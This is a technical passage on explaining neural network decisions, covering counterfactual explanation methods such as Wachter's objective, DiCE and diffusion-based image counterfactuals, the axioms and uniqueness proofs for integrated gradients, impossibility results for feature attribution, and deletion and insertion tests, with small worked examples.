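*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving counterfactual explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a rejected loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant can use this information without knowing the network's weights.

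A counterfactual explanation requires a search for a changed input. The search usually uses the same derivatives as gradient-based attribution, but to decide how to change the input rather than to divide the score among the input features.

### The objective

Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. They look for the x′ that minimises

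λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the classifier's score, y′ is the target score, and d measures the distance from the original input x. The number λ sets how much a missed target counts compared with distance.

Take the small network with score min(x1, x2), which accepts applications that score at least 2. The application (1, 3) scores 1. Let the distance be the sum of the absolute changes. Raising x2 adds distance without raising the score, so only x1 should move. If x1 becomes t, somewhere between 1 and 2, the objective is

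λ(t − 2)² + (t − 1)

The derivative of the loss is zero at t = 2 − 1/(2λ), so with λ = 10 the search stops at 1.95, where the network still rejects the application. Near the target, the squared penalty falls more and more slowly while the distance grows at a constant rate, so the search always stops slightly short. Wachter and colleagues therefore repeat the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target. With λ = 100 the search stops at 1.995, and as λ increases further it approaches the correct answer, (2, 3).

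Now suppose the network accepts only scores of at least 4. Raising x1 alone increases the score until x1 reaches 3, the value of x2. After that both inputs have to rise, and the nearest accepted application is (4, 4). Integrated gradients gave x2 an attribution of zero for the same network and application. The two results are compatible because IG accounts for the rise from 0 at the baseline to the actual score of 1, and x2 never limited the score on that path. An applicant who took the zero to mean that x2 can be ignored would raise only x1 to 4 and be rejected, because x2 would limit the score to 3.

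The objective for a larger network usually has many local minima, and a search can get stuck in a poor one. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### Measuring distance

The choice of distance determines which features change. Suppose a different network's score is x1 + x2 and an applicant needs two more points. If distance is the sum of squared changes, raising each input by 1 gives a distance of 2 and raising one input by 2 gives a distance of 4, so the search raises both inputs. Squared distance generally leads to small changes in many features, which are hard to explain.

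Wachter and colleagues recommend absolute changes, each divided by the typical spread of that feature in the data:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the median absolute difference between feature k's values and their median. If it is 1 for x1 and 2 for x2, the applicant can gain two points by raising x1 alone (a weighted distance of 2), both equally (1.5), or x2 alone (1). The search changes only x2 because that gives the smallest distance.

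Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student, recorded as black, had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28 and a below-average prediction. When they searched for a counterfactual with an average prediction using unscaled squared distance, the result set the student's race to −0.3, although race could only be 0 or 1 in this dataset. They then ran the search once for each permitted value and kept the closer result. This gave a valid value for race but a grade average of 5.3, far above any in their examples. With the distance they recommended, the grade average stayed at 3.3, the exam score rose to 33.5, and the student's race changed to white.

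### Feasible and varied answers for tables

That last answer is informative about the network, but the student can't act on it. Recourse is a change that a person could make to obtain a different decision, and the nearest counterfactual often doesn't provide it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, addressed this with a method called DiCE, which lets users fix some features, limit the range of others, and request several different counterfactuals at once. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, DiCE minimises

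(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K), with Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The determinant of the matrix K rewards variety among the counterfactuals. With two counterfactuals it equals 1 − K₁₂², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are a distance of 1 apart, and close to 1 if they are far apart. More variety generally means larger changes to the input, so λ₁ and λ₂ balance variety against small changes.

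DiCE also replaces the squared gap with a hinge loss, which falls linearly and reaches zero once the score is safely on the desired side. A squared gap to a target probability of 1 would keep changing the input to raise the probability well after the decision had flipped. The hinge also avoids the earlier problem of stopping short. On the small network, with the penalty λ × max(0, 2 − score), the search reaches a score of exactly 2 for any λ above 1.

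To limit the number of changed features, DiCE then undoes the smaller numerical changes one by one, stopping before the decision flips back. The original version needed the network's gradients. The current library can also work from the classifier's outputs alone by sampling points near the input.

Mothilal and colleagues ran DiCE on a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education and a service job, it returned four profiles. One was a self-employed 34-year-old with a doctorate. Another was married, had attended professional school and worked 57 hours a week instead of 45. Marriage probably appears because married people in the data earn more, but that doesn't mean marrying would raise her income.

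All four profiles flip the prediction, so they are valid. A counterfactual should also be plausible, meaning that the changed input looks like one that could occur in the real data. DiCE changes each feature independently, so it can suggest a higher degree without the years needed to earn it. Mothilal and colleagues found that more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed education in this dataset were infeasible, mostly for this reason. They filtered these out afterwards with rules such as "more education implies greater age". Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left out such causal rules, arguing that a full causal model is hard to build and that people can check their records for errors without one. Leaving them out is reasonable for finding errors, but someone planning a change needs to know what else will change with it.

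### Why a direct search fails on images

The same search on a photograph usually returns an image that looks identical to the original. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels ranges from 0 to 1, and the score's derivatives have an average size of 0.01. Moving every number by one brightness level, or 1/255, in the direction that raises the score changes it by about

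150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

if the score is roughly linear over such a small step. That may be enough to flip the decision, yet nobody would notice the change. The result is an adversarial example, and Wachter and colleagues described such an input as "a counterfactual by a different name".

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, held that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They said the difference lies in what the features mean to people, who use income as a concept but not the brightness of one pixel. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objected that a classifier that never made mistakes would still have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. On this account, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but it needn't be the nearest input with a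 different decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant who gets accepted by claiming two more pets has found an adversarial example, because pets have no bearing on whether the applicant will repay. If a higher salary changes the decision instead, the result is an ordinary counterfactual, because salary is relevant to repayment.

Freiesleben's distinction is convincing, but it depends on the true label, which the classifier can't supply. In practice, the same algorithm may return either a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and proved upper bounds on how much their results can differ.

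According to Freiesleben, images are especially prone to the problem because real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and photographs of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore probably off-distribution. Researchers disagree about the deeper cause. Some think networks pick up patterns that predict the label well but people don't perceive. If so, an adversarial change explains the network's prediction faithfully, but in terms of patterns people can't recognize.

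### Keeping images realistic

One remedy is adversarial training, since the same search produces visible changes on a network trained this way. As with heatmaps, however, adversarial training lowers accuracy and changes the network being explained, so most methods leave the classifier alone and use a separate generative model to restrict the search to realistic images.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image, and a second network that learns to tell these images from real photographs. The search then adjusts z instead of the pixels, minimising

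λ × loss(f(G(z)), y′) + d(x, G(z))

Every candidate is an image the generator can produce, so the search mostly can't return scattered pixel noise. Reconstruction is a weakness because details the generator can't reproduce change, even though the classifier may not depend on them.

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, have largely replaced GANs for this purpose. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, used one as a filter in a method called ACE:

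1. Add a little noise to the current image and let the diffusion model remove it.
2. Pass the cleaned image to the classifier and compute the loss for the target class.
3. Trace the gradient back through the cleaning steps and change the image accordingly. Repeat this about 50 times.
4. Mark the regions that changed most. Restore the original everywhere else, using the diffusion model to blend the two.

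Cleaning removes fine pixel patterns before they reach the classifier, so only larger, coherent changes can flip the decision. The last step is necessary because the diffusion model can introduce unrelated changes. For example, it may alter the hairstyle when the aim is to remove a smile.

Other methods guide the diffusion model while it generates the image. They cover the original in noise, then remove the noise step by step, nudging each step towards the target class with the classifier's gradient. The classifier learned from clean images, so it needs a clean preview at every step. DiME, the first method of this type, produces each preview by running a further series of denoising steps, which is slow. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, estimate it in one step. A noisy image is a known mixture of the clean image and noise, z = √ᾱ × x + √(1 − ᾱ) × ε, and the diffusion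 model predicts the noise ε, so solving for x gives

x ≈ (z − √(1 − ᾱ) × ε) / √ᾱ

MaskDiME also confines the edit to the pixels with the largest classifier gradients, usually the top 5% or 10%. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at one fixed level, chooses the editable region with SmoothGrad, and stops as soon as the target class is probable enough. It generated 1,000 counterfactuals for small face photographs in 6.4 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds each.

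These masks make the edits easier to interpret, but they make the counterfactual depend on a gradient-based attribution. If saturation makes the gradient small in a region that matters, the search may never change that region. Guo and colleagues present the match between their edits and SmoothGrad heatmaps as a strength, but both come from the classifier's gradients, so some agreement is to be expected.

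Other researchers design the search to favour changes that people find meaningful. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defines a counterfactual by the smallest change that is also semantically meaningful. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) uses a second, adversarially robust classifier to steer away from meaningless changes. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model through a layer of named concepts, which users switch on or off. These methods make the pictures easier to read but may make them less faithful to the network. If a network relies on patterns that people can't perceive, a method that permits only perceptible changes will hide that.

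A realistic counterfactual image may also flip the classifier's decision by exploiting a quirk of that classifier. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate the first and checked whether each counterfactual flipped both. In one test, on faces with an added copyright tag that correlated with smiling, DiME flipped 88.5% of the first network's decisions, but only 12% of those flips carried over to the second. Bender and colleagues count the other flips as unfaithful. Under the stricter meaning of faithfulness, a flip that works on only one network still shows how that network treats that image, though it is a poor guide to how the network treats other images.

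The SCE method searches for counterfactuals using a smoothed approximation of the classifier, then checks whether they also flip the original classifier's prediction. It blocks changes it has already used, so it has to find different ones. For a network that recognises blond hair, one counterfactual darkened the hair and another made the face more masculine. The second revealed that the network was using masculinity as a shortcut, which the first alone would not have shown.

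### Text

In text, a search for a counterfactual can't change a word by a small amount, and following the gradient from a word's embedding usually leads to a point that corresponds to no word. Recent methods therefore use a large language model to rewrite the text.

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses a procedure called iFlip, in which a language model writes counterfactuals to explain a separate classifier, BERT. The language model receives the text, its current label and the target label, and makes a minimal edit. BERT then classifies the edited text. If the label hasn't flipped, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The feedback can be BERT's confidence, a list of important words from an attribution method, or the language model's own written criticism.

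Retrying helps most where a single attempt often fails. With LLaMA 3.3 as the rewriter, one plain request changed the classifier's prediction for 92% of film reviews but only 42% of news articles. With written feedback, iFlip flipped over 99% and 90%, but the rewritten articles were less similar to the originals, so some of the gain came from larger edits. With attributions as feedback, it flipped 85% to 86% of the news articles, whether the important words came from SHAP, LIME, gradient times input or AttnLRP.

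A language model can also be the classifier and write counterfactuals for its own labels. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families to label a text, edit it so that their own label would change, and label the edited version. Larger models succeeded more often, and each doubling in size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in the success rate.

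Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the models to name the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words human annotators marked as evidence, but they flipped the label less often. These explanations would probably have convinced readers more, although they described the models' behaviour less well. This problem can be detected from the final labelling step, but not from a prose explanation alone.

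### What a single query can confirm

Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactuals are always truthful to the model because they show its actual output, whereas a LIME explanation is based on the output of an approximation. Anyone who can query the classifier can check a counterfactual by submitting the changed input, but no single query can confirm an attribution this way.

The query confirms that the decision flips, but not that the counterfactual is the closest one, because a search on a complex network can miss closer ones. It also doesn't show that every change was necessary. Freiesleben gives the example of a loan counterfactual that changes the applicant's gender even though the model ignores gender, which would make gender look like a cause of the rejection. When there are only a few changes, a user can test each by undoing it. For the counterfactual (4, 4) on the small network,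 undoing the change to x2 gives (4, 3), which scores 3, and undoing the change to x1 gives (1, 4), which scores 1. Neither flips the decision, so both changes are necessary. This test is much harder with an image, where thousands of pixels change together and don't divide naturally into separate changes.

A valid and minimal counterfactual still shows only one way across the decision boundary. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals found with the recommended distance changed race for both students recorded as black and for none of those recorded as white. These changes are evidence that the network used race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

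The same limitation applies to the small network. With acceptance at 2, the counterfactual (2, 3) changes only x1, and a network whose score was x1 would have the same counterfactual. The explanation is correct for both networks, but it can't show that the small network would reject the application again if x2 fell below 2. Requiring a score of 4 distinguishes the two networks, because the nearest accepted application is then (4, 4) for the small network and (4, 3) for the other.

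## What mathematical proofs show

No single query can confirm an attribution, and nobody knows the correct attribution in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues considered experiments such as altering the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the score falls. They concluded that they couldn't tell whether a bad result came from the unnatural images, a fault in the network or a fault in the attribution method. They therefore listed properties, called axioms, that any attribution method should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them.

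### The axioms behind integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) satisfies six of these, given a baseline and a score that is differentiable almost everywhere along the line from the baseline to the input:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the score gets zero.
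- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same score for every input get the same attributions.
- Linearity: if a network's score is a × f + b × g, its attributions are a times those for f plus b times those for g.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the score, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

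Most of the alternatives fail at least one. The plain gradient fails sensitivity, since it is zero wherever the score has levelled off. DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance. For inputs that are never negative, these two networks compute the same function:

A = ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2)

B = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2)

The score rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). In network A, the single unit's input rises by 2 and its output by 1, so DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies each feature's change by 0.5 and returns (1.5, −0.5). In network B, the inner unit's input rises by 3 and its output by 2, and the outer unit passes its input on unchanged, so the rule returns (2, −1). IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks because it uses only the function's derivatives.

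### The uniqueness claim and its corrections

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that the axioms lead to IG and to nothing else. Their argument uses path methods, which generalise IG to any route γ(t) from the baseline to the input:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Both claims are wrong as stated.

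The first step relies on a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a shared project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that the theorem assumes that costs never fall when someone demands more and that nobody's share is negative. A network's score can fall, so negative attributions must be allowed, and this also allows paths that double back. The small network min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), illustrates this.

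| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 3) | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 1 | 0 |
| Raise x1, then x2 | 0 | 1 |
| Raise x2, then x1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Once around the rectangle, then raise x1, then x2 | −1 | 2 |

The last route passes through (1, 0), (1, 3), (0, 3) and (0, 0) before starting again. It satisfies all four axioms but gives x1 a negative attribution, even though raising x1 never lowers the score. Lundstrom and colleagues excluded such results by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if the score never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. They proved that the methods satisfying this axiom, completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths that never double back.

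The second step failed for a simpler reason. The symmetry axiom applies only when the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, constructed a path that is straight in that case and curved otherwise, so it satisfies the axiom without being IG. They called their own counterexample artificial and saw no reason to use it in place of a straight line. But there is a method in practical use with a similar property: *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) contains a proof that its adaptive path preserves symmetry too. (That path depends on the network, so the method gives up linearity in general.)

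Lerma and Lucas also found a gap in the proof of completeness. A score can be differentiable almost everywhere but have no derivative anywhere on the line that IG uses. This happens for the small network at the input (2, 2), because the line from (0, 0) runs along the kink where x1 = x2. IG is undefined there, but software still returns a result, usually by setting the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. The result is then (2, 0) for x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) and (0, 2) for x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), although the two expressions define the same function. Each result violates symmetry, and the difference between them violates implementation invariance.

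Exact ties are rare in real data. Near-ties are more common, and IG is defined for them but unstable. It gives (2, 0) at (2, 2.01) and (0, 2) at (2.01, 2). Lundstrom and colleagues proved that IG can change this abruptly for ReLU networks, but that its rate of change is bounded when the network's gradient changes smoothly. Shapley values stay close to (1, 1) on both sides of the tie.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) proved several uniqueness theorems for IG in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, each with a different set of axioms. One theorem adds the requirement that attributions must not depend on units, so that a temperature gets the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, IG is the only one that satisfies both this requirement and symmetry.

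### Why Shapley values satisfy similar axioms and still disagree

The theorem about averages over paths covers both Shapley values and IG. Adding features one at a time traces a path along the edges of the box between the baseline and the input, and with n features there are n! such paths. Shapley values average over all of them, whereas IG uses the straight line through the interior. Both methods satisfy sensitivity, dummy, linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and symmetry. Symmetry does not constrain the attributions for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), because the two features have different values there.

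Choosing between integrated gradients (IG) and Shapley values requires an axiom that only one of them satisfies. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn discuss proportionality, which requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero and the score depends only on the sum of the features. For the score min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 3), IG gives (0.25, 0.75), in proportion to the values. Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), because either feature alone brings the score to its maximum.

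Proportionality makes sense if x1 and x2 are amounts of the same thing, such as money in two accounts, but much less sense if they are an income and an age. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves note that the axiom looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining networks.

Their other example is the score x1^100 × x2, where both features are 2 and the baseline is 0. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the score is zero if either feature is missing. IG gives x1 a share of 100/101, because x1 makes up 100 of the product's 101 factors. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, but someone asking what would happen without a feature would find it correct. They conclude that a single best attribution method probably doesn't exist, and that the less common axioms indicate where IG is preferable.

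### Links between perturbation and gradient methods

Although LIME queries altered inputs and gradient methods compute derivatives, the two approaches can give the same numbers. Agarwal and colleagues' result about LIME and SmoothGrad has a short derivation. Let LIME sample points x + ε, where ε is normal noise with standard deviation σ in every feature, and weight the samples equally. With many samples, the coefficient of feature i in the fitted linear model approaches

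E[εᵢ × f(x + ε)] / σ²

The density p of the noise satisfies ∂p/∂εᵢ = −εᵢ × p / σ². Integration by parts therefore moves the derivative from p to f, and the coefficient becomes

E[∂f/∂xᵢ (x + ε)]

This is SmoothGrad, the average gradient over noisy copies. With a finite number of samples, the two estimates differ by chance.

LIME on images switches superpixels off instead of adding noise. In 2021, Garreau and Mardaoui studied what this version converges to as the number of altered images grows, and found that a superpixel's coefficient is similar to the sum of its pixels' IG attributions. The reason is easiest to see for a linear score, Σ wᵢxᵢ. Switching off a superpixel lowers the score by the sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) over its pixels, where x′ᵢ is the replacement colour. LIME's linear model fits these changes exactly, however it weights the altered images, so the superpixel's coefficient equals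 this sum. Each term wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is also pixel i's IG attribution with the same baseline.

LIME and integrated gradients (IG) no longer agree where features interact strongly. For the function min(x1, x2) at the point (1, 3), the version of LIME that switches features on or off gave x1 and x2 equal coefficients, while IG attributed 1 to x1 and 0 to x2.

According to Sarpong and Commey, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule converges to IG in the limit of small input changes. Over a tiny step, the ratio of a unit's change in output to its change in input is nearly its derivative, so summing the results of many tiny steps along the straight line reproduces IG's integral.

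### Why complete attributions can be no better than guessing

An applicant who gets an attribution usually wants to know what would happen if a feature changed a little. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that complete and linear methods, which include IG and SHAP, may be no help with this at all.

Consider two networks with one input each:

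f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 4 × ReLU(x − 1)

With baseline 0 and input 2, f and g both go from 0 to 2, so every complete method gives x an attribution of 2 in both cases. But g rises to 3 at x = 1 and then falls. An applicant at x = 2 who needs a score of 2.5 should raise x to 2.5 under f but lower it to 1.5 under g, even though the attribution is the same.

In the general argument, the user chooses between two hypotheses, such as "raising x raises the score here" and "raising x lowers it", by applying any rule to the attribution, including a random one. Suppose the rule chooses "raises" with probability p when the attribution is 2. It is then right with probability p if the network is f and 1 − p if the network is g. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and tossed a weighted coin. So no rule can guarantee success rates for the two hypotheses that add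 up to more than 1.

With many features, the proof can use scores that are sums of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. For these scores, IG and SHAP give each feature its function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline, or minus its average value if there are several baselines. A counterexample can then be built by changing each function near the input and adjusting it elsewhere to keep all the attributions the same.

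The construction requires a class of models flexible enough to contain both versions. Linear models are not flexible enough, because their slope is the same everywhere, so an attribution does reveal its sign. Neural networks are, since g needs only one hidden unit. The input and the baselines must also be far enough apart to fit the compensating bend between them.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity, as those of IG and SHAP do. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Some inferences are still valid. For example, both attributions of 2 correctly account for the rise from the baseline, although it is a mistake to read them as slopes.

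The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME with nearby samples are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. At x = 2 the gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, so a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. The gradient can mislead for larger changes, since a network's slope may change just beyond the point where the gradient was taken. Han and colleagues' theorem about neighbourhoods sets a similar limit.

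### Worst cases and trained networks

One objection is that f and g are hand-picked. A guarantee can fail in the worst case and still hold for nearly every network that people train. If networks like g were rare, a user who always assumed that a positive attribution means a positive slope would usually be right.

Bilodeau and colleagues responded with an experiment and an average-case result, which averages over networks instead of considering only the least favourable one. Any such result depends on how common each network is. If f and g are equally likely, the attribution doesn't help the user tell them apart. If f is 99 times as likely as g, guessing "raises" will usually be right, but because of the user's prior knowledge and not the attribution. Mathematics alone can't supply these frequencies for trained networks.

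The experiment is therefore stronger evidence on this point. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on several tabular and image datasets and tested whether attributions could answer two kinds of question about the networks' behaviour near an input. Recourse questions were about which way to change a feature to get a better score. Shortcut questions were about whether the network depends on a particular feature, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray.

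On the tables, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better than guessing. On the images, no method did.

The results on tabular data are consistent with the theorem, because it doesn't cover the three methods that sometimes succeeded. On images, even the methods it doesn't cover failed, which is a reason to doubt that ordinary training produces networks simple enough for attributions to predict local behaviour. The tests covered only two tasks, though, and a heatmap could fail both and still help someone notice that a network relies on the snow rather than the wolf.

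### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know about the network and then querying it directly. To find out whether raising x by 0.5 raises the score, one can run the network on the input with x raised by 0.5. The score goes from 2 to 2.5 for f and from 2 to 1.5 for g, so one extra query answers a question that no complete attribution could answer. Checking a proposed counterfactual is a query of this kind.

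The number of queries needed depends on how wide a range the question covers and how many features can change. Suppose the score can't change by more than 10 for each unit of x, and the user wants to know it to within 0.1 everywhere in a range of width 1. Every point in the range must then be within 0.01 of a query, which takes 50 queries. This is far fewer than the roughly 1,000 that LIME typically uses. But the same spacing requires 2,500 queries if two features can change together, and more than 300 million if five can. Without a limit on how fast the score can change, no finite number of queries is enough, because the score could spike between them.

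Questions about averages take far fewer queries to answer. With 100 random queries, a user can estimate the share of small random changes that would raise the score with a standard error of at most five percentage points, regardless of the number of features. This estimate gives no guarantee about rare exceptions.

Direct queries also require the developer to know what to test. A developer who doesn't suspect the hospital's mark won't think to test it, and can't test every combination of pixels. An attribution map may suggest what to test, but the developer still needs to run the test.

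### Recourse and robustness

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proved that, in general, no single method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if its attributions point to a limited change that would give the user a better decision, and robust if a small change in the input never causes a large change in the explanation. This limit also applies to counterfactuals.

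The conflict arises even in a network with one input. Let the score be |x|, which two ReLUs can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network accepts applicants with a score of at least 1, and applicants can change x by at most 1.1. Someone at −0.5 can reach −1 but not 1, so a recourse-sensitive attribution must be negative there, meaning "lower x". For someone at 0.5, it must be positive. If the attribution is continuous in x, it must be zero somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1. Applicants in that range could get accepted by moving in either direction, but a zero attribution doesn't indicate a direction.

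Existing methods either fail to show which direction an applicant should move or give very different answers for similar applicants. The gradient is −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so it gives the right direction but jumps at zero. IG with baseline 0 gives |x|, which changes continuously but is 0.5 for applicants at both −0.5 and 0.5, although they need opposite advice. The nearest counterfactual is −1 for an applicant at −0.01 and 1 for an applicant at 0.01. Each answer is valid, but two almost identical applicants get opposite instructions. Fokkema and colleagues also constructed counterexamples for LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad.

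An applicant who receives a valid counterfactual is not harmed if a similar applicant would receive a different one. This lack of robustness is a bigger problem if the applicant's data contain small errors, or if two applicants compare their counterfactuals and conclude that the advice is arbitrary.

Returning several answers can avoid the conflict. In the example, the set {−1, 1} is correct for everyone near zero and doesn't jump. Fokkema and colleagues discuss this option for attributions, and methods such as DiCE already return several counterfactuals, although they do so to give people a choice. Fokkema and colleagues also found conditions under which some continuous functions allow recourse-sensitive attributions, and determined exactly which functions the impossibility result applies to when users can change only one feature.

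This theorem covers more methods than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, but it is a problem only for users who require robustness. Completeness and linearity cause problems even for users who accept explanations that change abruptly between similar inputs.

### A logical objection to SHAP

*Explainability is Not a Game*, a critique by Huang and Marques-Silva, compares Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal sufficient set, meaning one that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed. Taken together, the minimal sets of features whose change can flip the decision contain the same relevant features, so this definition agrees with counterfactual explanations about which features matter.

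The main example is a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It predicts 1 for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts 4 for arts students from non-urban households, 7 for arts students from urban households, and 0 for everyone else. For an urban honours student who studies science, the prediction is 1, and only her honours status is relevant. A second tree is identical except that it predicts 2 instead of 4 and 3 instead of 7. If every combination of features is equally likely, the exact Shapley values are as follows.

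| Feature | Tree with 4 and 7 | Tree with 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban household | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Field of study | −0.50 | −0.22 |

In the first tree, honours status is the only relevant feature, yet it gets an attribution of zero while both irrelevant features get nonzero attributions. Learning that the student is an honours student lowers the expected prediction in some orders of adding the features and raises it in others, and these changes cancel exactly. The two trees treat honours students identically, so the difference in attributions comes entirely from their predictions for other students.

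The example depends on treating the class labels as quantities. That is reasonable for a count of activities but not for classes such as "wolf" and "husky", where a user would explain the score of one class. If the output instead indicates whether the tree predicts 1, it is 1 for honours students and 0 for everyone else. The Shapley values are then 0.5 for honours status and 0 for the other two features, as they should be.

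Part of the objection remains. Huang and Marques-Silva also examined every non-constant function with four yes/no features and a yes/no output. None of these functions has zero values for all relevant features and nonzero values for all irrelevant ones, as the first tree does. But the most common of the milder faults they list occurs in more than 99% of the functions.

Shapley values can easily give nonzero values to irrelevant features in such functions. Suppose a bank accepts anyone who has a guarantor or owns a house, and an applicant has a guarantor but no house. The guarantor is enough for acceptance, so the house is irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally likely, the Shapley values are 0.375 for the guarantor and −0.125 for the missing house. The house's value is negative because Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be revealed, and when the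 house comes first, learning that the applicant has none lowers the chance of acceptance from 75% to 50%.

The −0.125 correctly measures an average effect over orders of arrival, but it would mislead an applicant who took it to mean that the missing house affected the bank's decision. The small network has the same ambiguity. If the network requires a score of 2, x1 = 1 guarantees that it will reject (1, 3), yet x2 has a Shapley value of 0.5.

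Logical explanations avoid this ambiguity because each one has a precisely defined guarantee. Finding them requires reasoning about all possible inputs rather than a sample, and Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that this computation is a drawback.

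## Tests that remove or change inputs in trained networks

Proofs establish what an attribution method can guarantee, but not how often it misleads on trained networks. To measure that, researchers remove the features that an attribution ranks highest and record how far the network's score falls. They can run this test on any trained network without knowing the correct attribution in advance. The result depends heavily on what replaces the removed features and how researchers summarise the changes in score.

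### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the network's score after each step. The deletion curve plots these scores against the number of features removed. A low average is good because it means the score depended on the features removed first. An insertion test starts from an empty input, such as a black or blurred image, and restores features in the same order, so a high average is good.

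Suppose a network's score for "bicycle" is 0.5 if both wheels are visible, plus 0.4 if the handlebars or the saddle (or both) are visible. A photograph showing all four parts scores 0.9. Ranking A is left wheel, handlebars, saddle, right wheel. Ranking B is handlebars, left wheel, right wheel, saddle.

| Parts removed or restored | A, deletion | B, deletion | A, insertion | B, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
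| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.65 |

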